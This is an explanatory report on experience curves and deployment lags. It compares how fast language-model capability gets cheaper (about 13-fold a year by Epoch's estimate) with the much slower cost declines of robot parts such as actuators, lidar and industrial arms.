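# Falling costs of robots and of language models as predictors of how soon AI is deployed

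## What are experience curves and deployment lags?

An experience curve is a regular pattern in how production costs fall. A deployment lag is the delay between a machine's first success at a task and its routine use. Some forecasters use experience curves to predict deployment lags, because they think the speed at which a technology gets cheaper indicates how soon people will use it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of language-model capability has been falling about 13-fold a year. Robots get cheaper far more slowly. A firm can also copy a model to every office overnight once the model can draft a contract as well as a lawyer, whereas a factory has to build each laundry-folding robot, with its own motors, joints and cameras.

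Digital AI is AI whose inputs and outputs are data, so it needs only computers to do its work. Embodied AI acts through a physical machine with sensors and actuators. An actuator is the unit that moves a robot's joint. A self-driving car is embodied AI because every additional car needs a chassis, sensors and a place on a production line. Part of its cost still behaves like that of a digital system, because its driving software can be copied as freely as any other program and a company can update its whole fleet overnight.

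The distinction applies to systems, not occupations. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson counts any part of a job as "cognitive" if someone could do it remotely or if the human brain does it. By that definition, much of a plumber's work is cognitive, including making sense of what the plumber sees. Digital AI could in principle take over some of this work while a person still did the manual work on the pipe.

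### The formula

If the first unit of a product costs c₁, the experience curve puts the cost of the nth unit at

c(n) = c₁ × n^(−b)

where n counts every unit made so far and b is a positive constant that differs from product to product. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls at each doubling, which is 1 − 2^(−b). McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2002), in *Learning Curves and Technology Assessment*, give a typical case: an exponent of 0.32 means that each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost, a learning rate of 20%. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes the curve becomes a straight line.

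If the first unit of a machine costs $100,000 and the learning rate is 20%, the second unit costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth $51,200. After ten doublings, production reaches 1,024 units and the unit cost falls to about $10,700, or 11% of the original (0.8^10). The first doubling took one extra machine and the tenth took 512, because each further 20% fall requires twice as many additional machines as the one before.

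Modest differences in the learning rate have very large effects on how much a manufacturer must build:

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost after ten doublings | Growth in cumulative production that halves the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 60% of the start | about 11,700-fold |
| 10% | 0.15 | 35% | about 96-fold |
| 20% | 0.32 | 11% | about 8.6-fold |
| 30% | 0.51 | 3% | about 3.8-fold |

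The formula has no term for time, as McDonald and Schrattenholzer stress. A product with a 20% learning rate might halve in cost in two years or in forty, so turning the learning rate into a yearly rate requires knowing how fast production grows.

### From aircraft hours to whole industries

People in the aircraft industry noticed the pattern before anyone published it. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) dates the first reported observation to 1925 and credits it to the commander of an air base. Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, developed the formula. In 1936 he plotted the cost of aircraft against their place in the production sequence and found that the points lay close to a line on logarithmic scales. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that Wright's hypothesis concerned the average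 labour cost of all the aircraft made so far. Later writers usually apply the same formula to the cost of the newest unit, and once many units have been made, the two costs fall at the same rate.

Wright's use of cumulative production to explain falling costs was something of an accident. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that, over years of data gathering, one of Wright's series included fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. With so few aircraft, a monthly rate of output would have been hard to measure. Wright may not have cared whether costs fell because of the total number built or the pace of building.

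That ambiguity has never been fully resolved, and Mishina's own case shows why. In September 1941 Boeing's Seattle plant delivered its first five production-version B-17 bombers, which took 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Fitting the standard curve to the monthly data gives a learning rate of 27.9%. But monthly output rose from five aircraft to a peak of 362 over much the same period, so experience and scale grew together, and it is hard to tell from a regression on such data which of them cut the hours. Boeing then began to wind down the programme, and in December 1944 each airframe took 21,357 hours, although cumulative production was higher than ever and the simple formula therefore predicts that hours should have kept falling.

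The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, named the experience curve in 1966. Bruce Henderson explains in *The Experience Curve* that the older "learning curve" covered only direct labour, where hours typically fell by 10 to 15% each time accumulated output doubled. The consultants extended the idea to the whole cost of a product. Their main evidence came from semiconductor prices, many of which fell by about 25%, after inflation, with each doubling of the industry's accumulated output.

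Experience curves reflect much more than workers and engineers getting better at a job. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) analyzed more than 4,400 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025 and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload. Within a single family of rockets, the fall was only about 6%. Much of the difference came from payload moving to cheaper rockets. A price forecast for a new machine therefore depends on whether the learning rate it uses describes one design or a whole category in which better designs replace worse ones.

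### How far the regularity holds

Henderson thought the effect was so universal that its absence was almost a sign of mismanagement. But Our World in Data's *Learning curves* says that most technologies do not follow the curve, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Part of this disagreement is about learning rates. In McDonald and Schrattenholzer's table of 42 energy-related learning rates, hydropower plants in industrial countries have a rate of 1.4%, coal plants 7.6% and European solar power systems 35%. If an industry has a low learning rate and has already produced so much that the next doubling of cumulative production takes decades, its costs will seem to have stopped falling.

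In the same table, gas turbine combined-cycle plants have a learning rate of −11% because they became more expensive between 1981 and 1991. McDonald and Schrattenholzer suggest that a few dominant sellers may have kept prices up. Most published curves use prices, which include the seller's profit margin, because manufacturers seldom disclose their costs. Henderson saw a related pattern in some semiconductors, whose prices stayed constant for long periods before falling steeply.

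The experience curve forecasts costs fairly well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested it against other rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting each rule only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, gave the best forecasts, but a much cruder rule, that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate. The sample included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, so it may well favour products that succeeded.

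*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studies 51 products and explains why the cruder rule, that costs fall by a fixed percentage per year, predicts so well. Cumulative production tends to grow at a steady exponential rate, and when it does, a fixed percentage fall per doubling of production gives the same prediction as a fixed percentage fall per year. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that making more units lowers the cost. Causation could also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more. Lafond and colleagues use the name "Wright's law" partly to stay neutral on the cause.

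The best test of whether production lowers costs comes from the Second World War, when military need, not low prices, determined how many weapons the United States ordered. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied that period and, according to Our World in Data, found that prices fell quickly while wartime production surged and more slowly once demand shrank. This suggests that production does lower costs, at least in a war economy. If experience also drives the fall in robot costs, early buyers who pay high prices help make robots affordable sooner for everyone else. Their purchases have much less effect if costs fall mostly with the passage of time.

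### Deployment lag and its three waits

A deployment lag is the time from the first demonstration of a task at a human standard to routine use of the technology for a substantial share of that work. Neither point has an exact date. Demonstrations usually take place in easier conditions than a workplace, and a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan warns against treating AI's success rate on a set of tasks as the share that firms could automate today. The end point depends on what counts as "substantial". The lag is measured for tasks rather than jobs because jobs are bundles of tasks, as Narayanan puts it in slides for the World Bank.

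In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns them into products, and adoption and diffusion, and argue that these happen on different timescales. Their later guide, AI as Normal Technology, adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. To predict the delay, though, it helps to separate it by cause.

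One cause of deployment lag is the wait for cost parity, the point at which a machine does a task to the required standard for no more than a human worker costs. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* bases its model of automation on this comparison and illustrates it with a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 each, and checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work, so a camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system costs. Different kinds of employers reach parity for the same task at different times. A large industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers and might reach parity years earlier with identical technology.

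The experience curve can be used to calculate how many machines must be built before they cost the same as workers. Suppose a machine costs c₀ per unit of work after n₀ machines have been built, and a worker costs w for the same work. If w stays fixed, the machine reaches parity when cumulative production reaches n₀ × (c₀/w)^(1/b). McDonald and Schrattenholzer call the equivalent figure for power plants the break-even capacity. In their example, a technology starts at $2 per watt and has to reach $1. It gets there after 9 gigawatts if the learning rate is 20%, and after 96 gigawatts if the rate is 10%. The extra money that buyers or governments must spend in the meantime is $2 billion at the 20% rate and $16 billion at the 10% rate.

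A second delay comes from building enough units. Even after a laundry robot reaches cost parity, most laundries will have to wait for one if the world's factories can make only a few thousand a year. Digital AI has a milder version of this limit, because copying a model costs almost nothing but each running copy needs a computer with chips that somebody has to build.

Organisations and rules then have to adapt to the system. A law firm must decide who checks the machine's drafts and who answers for a mistake, and a regulator may have to license a driverless vehicle before it carries anyone. Some of this work can start early. Legislators can write rules for delivery robots while the robots are still too expensive to use, and a manufacturer can build a factory in expectation of parity. The three waits therefore overlap, and adding them together would overstate the total delay. In embodied AI,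 the wait for parity and the wait for units are especially hard to separate, because each robot sold at a price above parity helps lower the cost of the next.

A cost curve bears directly only on how long it takes to reach cost parity. Even that depends on wages and on how fast production grows, which cannot be read from the curve. Lower prices attract buyers, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand, but they do not remove the delays from training staff and changing laws.

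The length of these waits matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy or far exceeding humans. Sources define its start and end differently. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines it as ending at superintelligence, while Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures the years from AI that could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them.

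That measure depends heavily on how Davidson defines "readily". He counts a task once organisations would profit from making the necessary changes, they could finish within a year if they made it a priority, and enough copies of the AI can run to replace the people who do the work. The first condition corresponds closely to cost parity and the last to sufficient units. However, organisations need not have made the changes, and Davidson's model leaves out the lag between developing AI and deploying it. A takeoff could therefore be complete by this measure while people still did much of the cognitive work and nearly all of the physical work.

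## How fast does a fixed level of language-model capability get cheaper?

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any available language model reaches a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). This price can fall a long way even though developers seldom change what they charge for a model after its release. Most of the fall happens when a new model matches an older one's score for less money.

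Epoch AI's main study of this decline, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks since 2023. The benchmarks cover mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. The study priced whole answers, comparing different models, reasoning settings and limits on output length. The cost of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

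The pace varied by subject. Costs fell 39–43% a quarter for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% for mathematics (16- to 19-fold), according to Roodman and Bye's summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). A single benchmark can also depart from the average for a long time. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecast of the price of one skill a year ahead could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

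The study's best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, which Roodman and Bye call o3. It could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall, or roughly 80-fold a year. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026 (Willison, 2026). If Epoch's figure uses the reduced price, that cut accounts for a factor of five in the overall fall.

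### Prices fall fastest when a capability is new

The 13-fold figure averages over capabilities of different ages, and costs fall faster for newer ones. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, according to Roodman and Bye, the cost falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

Suppose a task costs $100 when AI first manages it. If the pace slows smoothly from the first of those rates to the second over two years and then stays there, the price path looks quite different from one with a constant 13-fold decline:

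| Years since AI first managed the task | Price if the fall slows with age | Price at a constant 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $2.70 | $7.70 |
| 2 | $0.28 | $0.59 |
| 3 | $0.06 | $0.05 |

The two paths meet again after about three years, but most of the fall in price comes in the first year, and the wait for cost parity begins when the capability is new. A forecaster who uses the 13-fold figure for every task will therefore probably overestimate the wait for tasks that AI has only just learned to do, and will underestimate it for tasks that AI managed years ago but that still cost too much.

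Roodman and Bye offer one possible explanation for the slowdown. A company that reaches a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up and better technology brings the cost down. Prices then fall more slowly because less of the premium remains.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a related pattern when they grouped models into bands by GPQA Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Although the bands are based on skill rather than age, models generally reached the low scores first. In one middle band, the price of closed models suddenly dropped while the price of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition caused the drop, since a purely technical advance should have made both kinds cheaper.

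Another analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, found that prices of openly licensed models fall less than prices in general and that the falls differ less between strong and weak models. This roughly fits the premium explanation, because many companies can offer the same open model and none of them can charge much extra for it. Still, Gundlach and colleagues found that even among open-weight models the stronger ones got cheaper faster, so a vanishing premium is unlikely to be the full explanation. They suggest that some technical improvements may help strong models more.

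### Why estimates of the decline disagree

Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a slower overall pace than Epoch, 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text each model had processed and produced on a benchmark, which gave them the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

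where t is time in years and the logit is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are hard. The coefficient β₂ captures how the price changes over a year among models with the same score, and e^(−β₂) is the yearly fall. They fitted it mainly to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a cost-conscious buyer would ignore the rest.

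The estimated fall was 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, it was 4.7-fold, but that estimate came from only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes the possibility of no fall at all. Epoch's 13-fold figure is within the interval for mathematics and just above the one for GPQA Diamond.

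Epoch's earlier estimate was much less precise. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025) put the fall at anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 got 33% of the questions right and cost $37.50 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). By December 2024, Phi 4 got 53% right at $0.12 per million. Epoch warned at the time that the steepest falls were all recent and might not last.

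Measuring price per token explains much of the difference. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch's 2026 study both account for this, but a per-token price does not. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute their lower figure to leaving out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and to having almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In a later newsletter, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch agreed that its 2025 estimate was not ideal evidence, partly because it did not account for reasoning models.

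*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It uses 21,024 posted prices to build a quality-adjusted price index, like those economists use for computers, that tracks the typical price per token at a given level of capability. The index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when batches of new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

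A fall of 40% and a fall of 92% (13-fold) can both be accurate, because Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, where many buyers stay with models that are no longer the best value, while Epoch tracks only the lowest prices. Epoch's approach is better suited to forecasting cost parity, since when a firm could afford to automate a task depends on the price of the cheapest adequate model.

Zhu raises a problem that could also affect Epoch's figure. Six of the benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones show signs that their questions have leaked into training data. Such leaks would inflate newer models' scores and make capability seem to get cheaper faster than it does. When Zhu leaves those six out, the estimated decline is smaller, but how much smaller depends heavily on the statistical method.

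Other estimates are well above 13-fold. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses two coding benchmarks, and halving every two months means a 64-fold fall in a year. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives about 73-fold a year on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall per year |
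|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | A token from a model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| MIRI | A given score on a combined index | about 73-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | A given score on coding benchmarks | about 64-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, September 2026 | A given score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks | 5- to 10-fold |
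| Zhu | A typical token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

A fall of 5-fold to 20-fold a year seems a reasonable working range for the price of a fixed level of capability, with much faster falls in the capability's first year.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the decline into three causes. They assumed that companies hosting open-weight models charge little more than their costs, because anyone else could host the same model. The fall in open-weight prices then shows technical progress alone, and whatever closed models add to it reflects shrinking profit margins. They also took the cost of a given amount of chip performance to fall by 30% a year. What remains they attribute to algorithms, by which they mean every technical gain apart from hardware. The factors multiply:

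| Benchmark | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | Total fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.7-fold |

Better algorithms reduce prices about 3-fold a year on both tests, and competition accounts for almost all the difference between the totals. This agreement makes the 3-fold figure look fairly reliable, although both rows use the same assumption about hosts' margins.

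One of the largest algorithmic gains is that small models now match older large ones and need less computation for every token. In Epoch's 2025 data, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored 45% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in July 2023 and cost $0.56 per million tokens. Fourteen months later, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost $0.08.

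Distillation is one way to make such models. A developer trains a small model to imitate many worked solutions written by a large one. The small model gains much of the large model's ability without repeating the computation that first produced it. Another method, the mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and runs only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models of this type offered the best value at moderate and high cost levels, while conventional models remained cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy.

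Newer models also use fewer tokens to reach an answer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the total cost fell about 3-fold rather than almost 9-fold. A 3-fold drop over eight months is equivalent to about 5-fold a year.

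Better serving software, which runs a model for its users, lowers the cost of every token with little or no change to the model's answers. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. OpenAI credited its July 2026 price cuts partly to such improvements, and Willison reports that the company used another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, for some of the work. Sol improved how the company spread requests across its computers and found calculations that the software could prepare in advance or skip. If models keep contributing like this, prices could keep falling even if human engineering does not speed up.

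Epoch AI expects a limit to how far smaller models can cut costs, because below some size a model will be too small for general work, however well its developers distil it. The 4.7-fold pace for two-year-old capabilities may be a sign that the easy savings are already running out.

### Do subsidies explain the fall?

AI companies have spent a lot of investors' money, so their prices may be low partly because they are willing to lose money on each customer. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr suggested that adding the companies' losses back in would make the price curve much flatter.

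However, a subsidy affects the rate of decline only if it keeps growing. A company that always charges half of its costs will show the same yearly percentage fall in price as one that charges all of them. For a 5-fold yearly fall in costs to look like a 13-fold fall, the share of costs that customers pay would have to shrink 2.6-fold every year. After three years, that share would be about 6% of what it was at the start. Subsidies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two rates, let alone the whole decline in price.

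The prices of open-weight models provide a second check. Companies that host someone else's model have less reason to sell at a loss for years, yet Gundlach and colleagues found that prices in this market still fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year. The check is imperfect because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that many hosts set prices close to the developer's official price. If they are copying that price, theirs could also reflect a developer's subsidy. Subsidies could plausibly explain some of the difference between 5-fold and 13-fold, but probably not the first 5-fold.

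A firm deciding whether to automate a task this year can treat a subsidised price like any other. But if it reorganises its work around that price, it risks the price going up later.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

The best available model has become more expensive to run. On the same three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because each new record took larger models and much longer reasoning. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the new best model costs 10 times as much to run.

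The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models will remain a burden, because a developer pays for training once but for computation every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied that the burden is temporary for any particular task. In its example, rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price falls 10-fold each year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

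Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that rising costs can mean that models are doing larger tasks. A model doing a week of human work will cost more than one answering a question, even if both cost the same small fraction of what a person would be paid for the same work. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks. If so, rising costs at the frontier are not evidence that AI is becoming less competitive with human labour.

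Falling prices therefore help a firm most when it needs only a fixed level of capability. Once a model sorts invoices accurately enough, a company can stop looking for better ones, and its costs can fall as that level of accuracy gets cheaper. The bill may never fall for a company that competes on the quality of its software, because it may keep buying the best model.

### What finished work costs

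Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Distilled models in particular tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, according to Epoch AI, and they fail more easily on unfamiliar problems. The cheapest model with a given score may therefore do worse in real use than an older model with the same score.

List prices can also mislead buyers. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that in 32% of pairings the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks. The same model answering the same question used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run as on another.

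CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by Benjamin Dichter, comes closer to the cost of real work. Dichter used the Artificial Analysis index, which gives about a third of its weight to multi-step tasks, and found that the price of one level of capability fell from $1.22 a task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. He also priced a real project that involves reading about 10,000 scientific papers and judging whether each one reused a shared dataset. In March, using a good enough model would have cost several thousand dollars, and by August the price was a little over a hundred. A year earlier, no model was good enough. This is only one project, and its thousands of small, similar judgements suit a cheap model unusually well.

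Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because the token counts all came from one measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. There still seems to be no long series showing what businesses pay for finished work that someone has checked and accepted.

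Such a series would include the cost of retries, which falls along with the model's price. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) measured the average cost of a correct answer. If one attempt costs 10 cents and a quarter of attempts succeed, a correct answer costs 40 cents. When the price of an attempt falls 13-fold, so does the price of a correct answer, if the success rate stays the same. They also found that most of the savings came from better models, and that having a model answer several times and take a vote, or revise its own work, rarely improved results enough to justify the extra cost.

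The calculation leaves out the cost of checking the answers. Software can do some of the checking. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI moved the automatic review feature in its coding tool Codex from GPT-5.4 to Luna and expected the cost to drop about 10-fold. When a person has to check the work, the cost depends on their wage and how long it takes. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary called the full cost of dependable work "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

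For example, suppose using a model to draft a contract costs $20 and a lawyer's time to check it costs $10. If the model's price falls 13-fold a year and the checking time stays the same, the total falls from $30 to $11.54 after one year and $10.12 after two. Another 13-fold fall in the third year saves 11 cents.

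## How fast do sensors, actuators and whole robots get cheaper?

Better software and cheaper chips bring down the price of language models, but they matter much less to the cost of building a robot, since most of the money goes on moving parts. In a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape, actuators alone make up about half the cost of materials. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* divides a humanoid's bill of materials (the cost of all the parts in one machine) like this:

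| Part | Share of the cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Move the joints |
| Sensing | 10–20% | Detects surroundings, balance, force and touch |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | Interprets the sensors and directs the joints |
| Structure | 5–10% | Holds the machine together |
| Batteries | 5–10% | Power it away from a socket |

Wiring, cooling and other small items make up the rest. The quarterly report *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) from Hesai, a Chinese company that sells actuator modules, also puts these modules at more than 50% of a humanoid's material cost.

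If actuators are half the cost of a humanoid robot and everything else in it becomes ten times cheaper, the robot still costs 55% of what it did before. How fast humanoids get cheaper therefore depends mostly on how fast their actuators do.

Much of a joint's cost is in its speed reducer. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so the joint needs this gearbox to lower the speed and increase the force enough to lift a heavy limb. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid. Joints need different types, with sturdy planetary gearboxes in the thighs and compact strain wave gears in the wrists and fingers.

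These gears must be precise because a small error at the joint grows larger at the end of the limb. If a shoulder gear has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by more than a millimetre. Manufacturers therefore work to tolerances of micrometres. According to McKinsey, this precision requires dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and customers test a new supplier's gears for a long time before relying on them.

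### Parts that robots share with cars and phones

Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, has fallen in price faster than any other robot part with a clear recent record. Dividing Hesai's published revenue by the number of lidars it ships gives a rough average price. In 2024 the company took in over 2 billion yuan and shipped more than 500,000 lidars, according to ChartMill, or about 4,000 yuan each. Hesai (2025) reported revenue of 795.4 million yuan and shipments of 441,398 units for the third quarter of 2025, or about 1,800 yuan each. Figures in 刘 (2026), *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, give an average of about 1,340 yuan ($200) a year later.

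That is a fall of about 40% a year. The earlier revenue includes some sales of other things, but the fall is still 38% a year if all of Hesai's 2026 revenue is counted too.

Some of the fall in revenue per lidar comes from customers buying simpler models, but production costs have clearly fallen too. Pulse 2.0's *Hesai* reports that Hesai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell only from 42.5% to 40.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per lidar fell by 32% over the same year, so the cost of making one must have fallen by nearly as much. Shipments grew 65% in the year to the third quarter. If Hesai's cumulative output grew at a similar pace, its learning rate is between 25% and 33%.

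Car makers are paying for most of this progress. Of the 729,700 lidars that Hesai shipped in the third quarter of 2026, about 638,100 went into driver-assistance systems and 91,600 into robots.

Cameras and motion sensors depend even less on robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes 7 billion cameras a year and 31 billion MEMS sensors, the tiny chips phones use to detect movement. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. Doubling the number of robots therefore adds almost nothing to the cumulative production of cameras, so a learning rate for robots doesn't predict what cameras will cost.

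But cheap consumer parts do not always suit robots. A two-legged robot has to correct its balance constantly, and McKinsey warns that some motion sensors respond too slowly or drift too much for that. Vision hardware from self-driving cars is often too bulky or uses too much power, so engineers have to repackage it.

Motors and batteries benefit from the growth of electric cars. Qian (2025), in *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*, reports a finding by the consultancy Bain that the material cost of new energy vehicles, mostly electric cars, fell by 50 to 60% in a decade. That is only 7 to 9% a year, but it covers the whole car, and battery costs may have fallen faster than the rest. Motor prices could also rise, because motors need strong permanent magnets, which contain rare-earth metals. China refines about 90% of the supply of these metals, and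 McKinsey notes that China's recent changes to export licences have unsettled the market.

Onboard computers get cheaper as chips do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which matches the 30% yearly fall in cost that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Robot makers may not spend less on computing, though, because a developer who can afford more will probably run a larger model. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) puts the need for local computing at more than 200 trillion operations a second.

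### Parts that few other industries need

Robot sales have to cover more of the cost of developing the most specialised parts. For example, only a few companies make planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line, and the other markets for these screws are small. Six-axis force sensors measure pushes and twists in every direction, including how hard a robot is gripping or leaning on something. Each sensor needs careful calibration, and McKinsey says manufacturers have automated little of that work.

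Public prices for these parts are harder to find than prices for lidar, but Hesai's accounts put an upper limit on the average price of its actuator modules. The division that sells them, along with a 3D-scanning product, had revenue of 90.5 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped about 23,400 modules. The modules therefore sold for an average of at most about 3,900 yuan ($580), even if they brought in all the revenue. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 28 joint actuators in its body, and that many modules would cost up to about $16,000. Optimus has another 50 actuators in its hands. Hesai's division lost about 83 million yuan that quarter, so it may well be selling modules for less than they cost to make.

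Roland Berger says that critical parts such as actuators need to become 50 to 90% cheaper before humanoids can succeed commercially. In its model of the 2035 market, the body actuators of an advanced humanoid cost $4,000 in total. With 25 to 35 actuators in each robot, that is about $115 to $160 each.

Prices could plausibly fall steeply, because so few of the most specialised parts have been made that their cumulative output can double quickly. Bain expects roller screws and six-axis force sensors, which it estimates make up about 40% of a humanoid's production cost, to become 70–80% cheaper. It expects the whole bill of materials to fall more slowly, from $40,000–50,000 to $10,000–20,000 by 2035, or roughly 10% a year.

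These forecasts come from firms that sell advice to companies considering the market, which gives the firms a reason to make it look attractive. Speed reducers are also a less promising case than roller screws, because manufacturers already make about 12 million strain wave gears a year, so cumulative output will take longer to double.

### What happened to the price of industrial arms

Industrial arms have a much longer price history than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, has collected data on them for decades. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) calculates average prices by dividing each country's total sales value by the number of robots delivered.

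| Market | Earliest price | Latest price | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $99,200 (1990) | $49,700 (2019) | −2.4% |
| North America | $112,100 (1990) | $52,800 (2019) | −2.6% |
| South Korea | $39,200 (1993) | $21,700 (2019) | −2.2% |
| China | $51,400 (2007) | $32,000 (2019) | −3.9% |
| Italy | $102,800 (1990) | $173,400 (2008) | +2.9% |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1990 and 2019, so the real price of an arm in North America fell by about three-quarters, or nearly 5% a year. Prices also fluctuated widely. The average German arm cost less in 2001, at $46,500, than in 2019. Exchange rates explain some of these fluctuations.

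The average price of robots can fall even if no model gets cheaper, because factories may buy more small arms and fewer large ones. The federation says that many recent sales have been of smaller, cheaper robots. The average can also understate how much cheaper robots have become, because it doesn't account for improvements in quality. An arm from 2019 may be faster and more accurate than one from 1990, so a buyer who pays the same gets more for the money.

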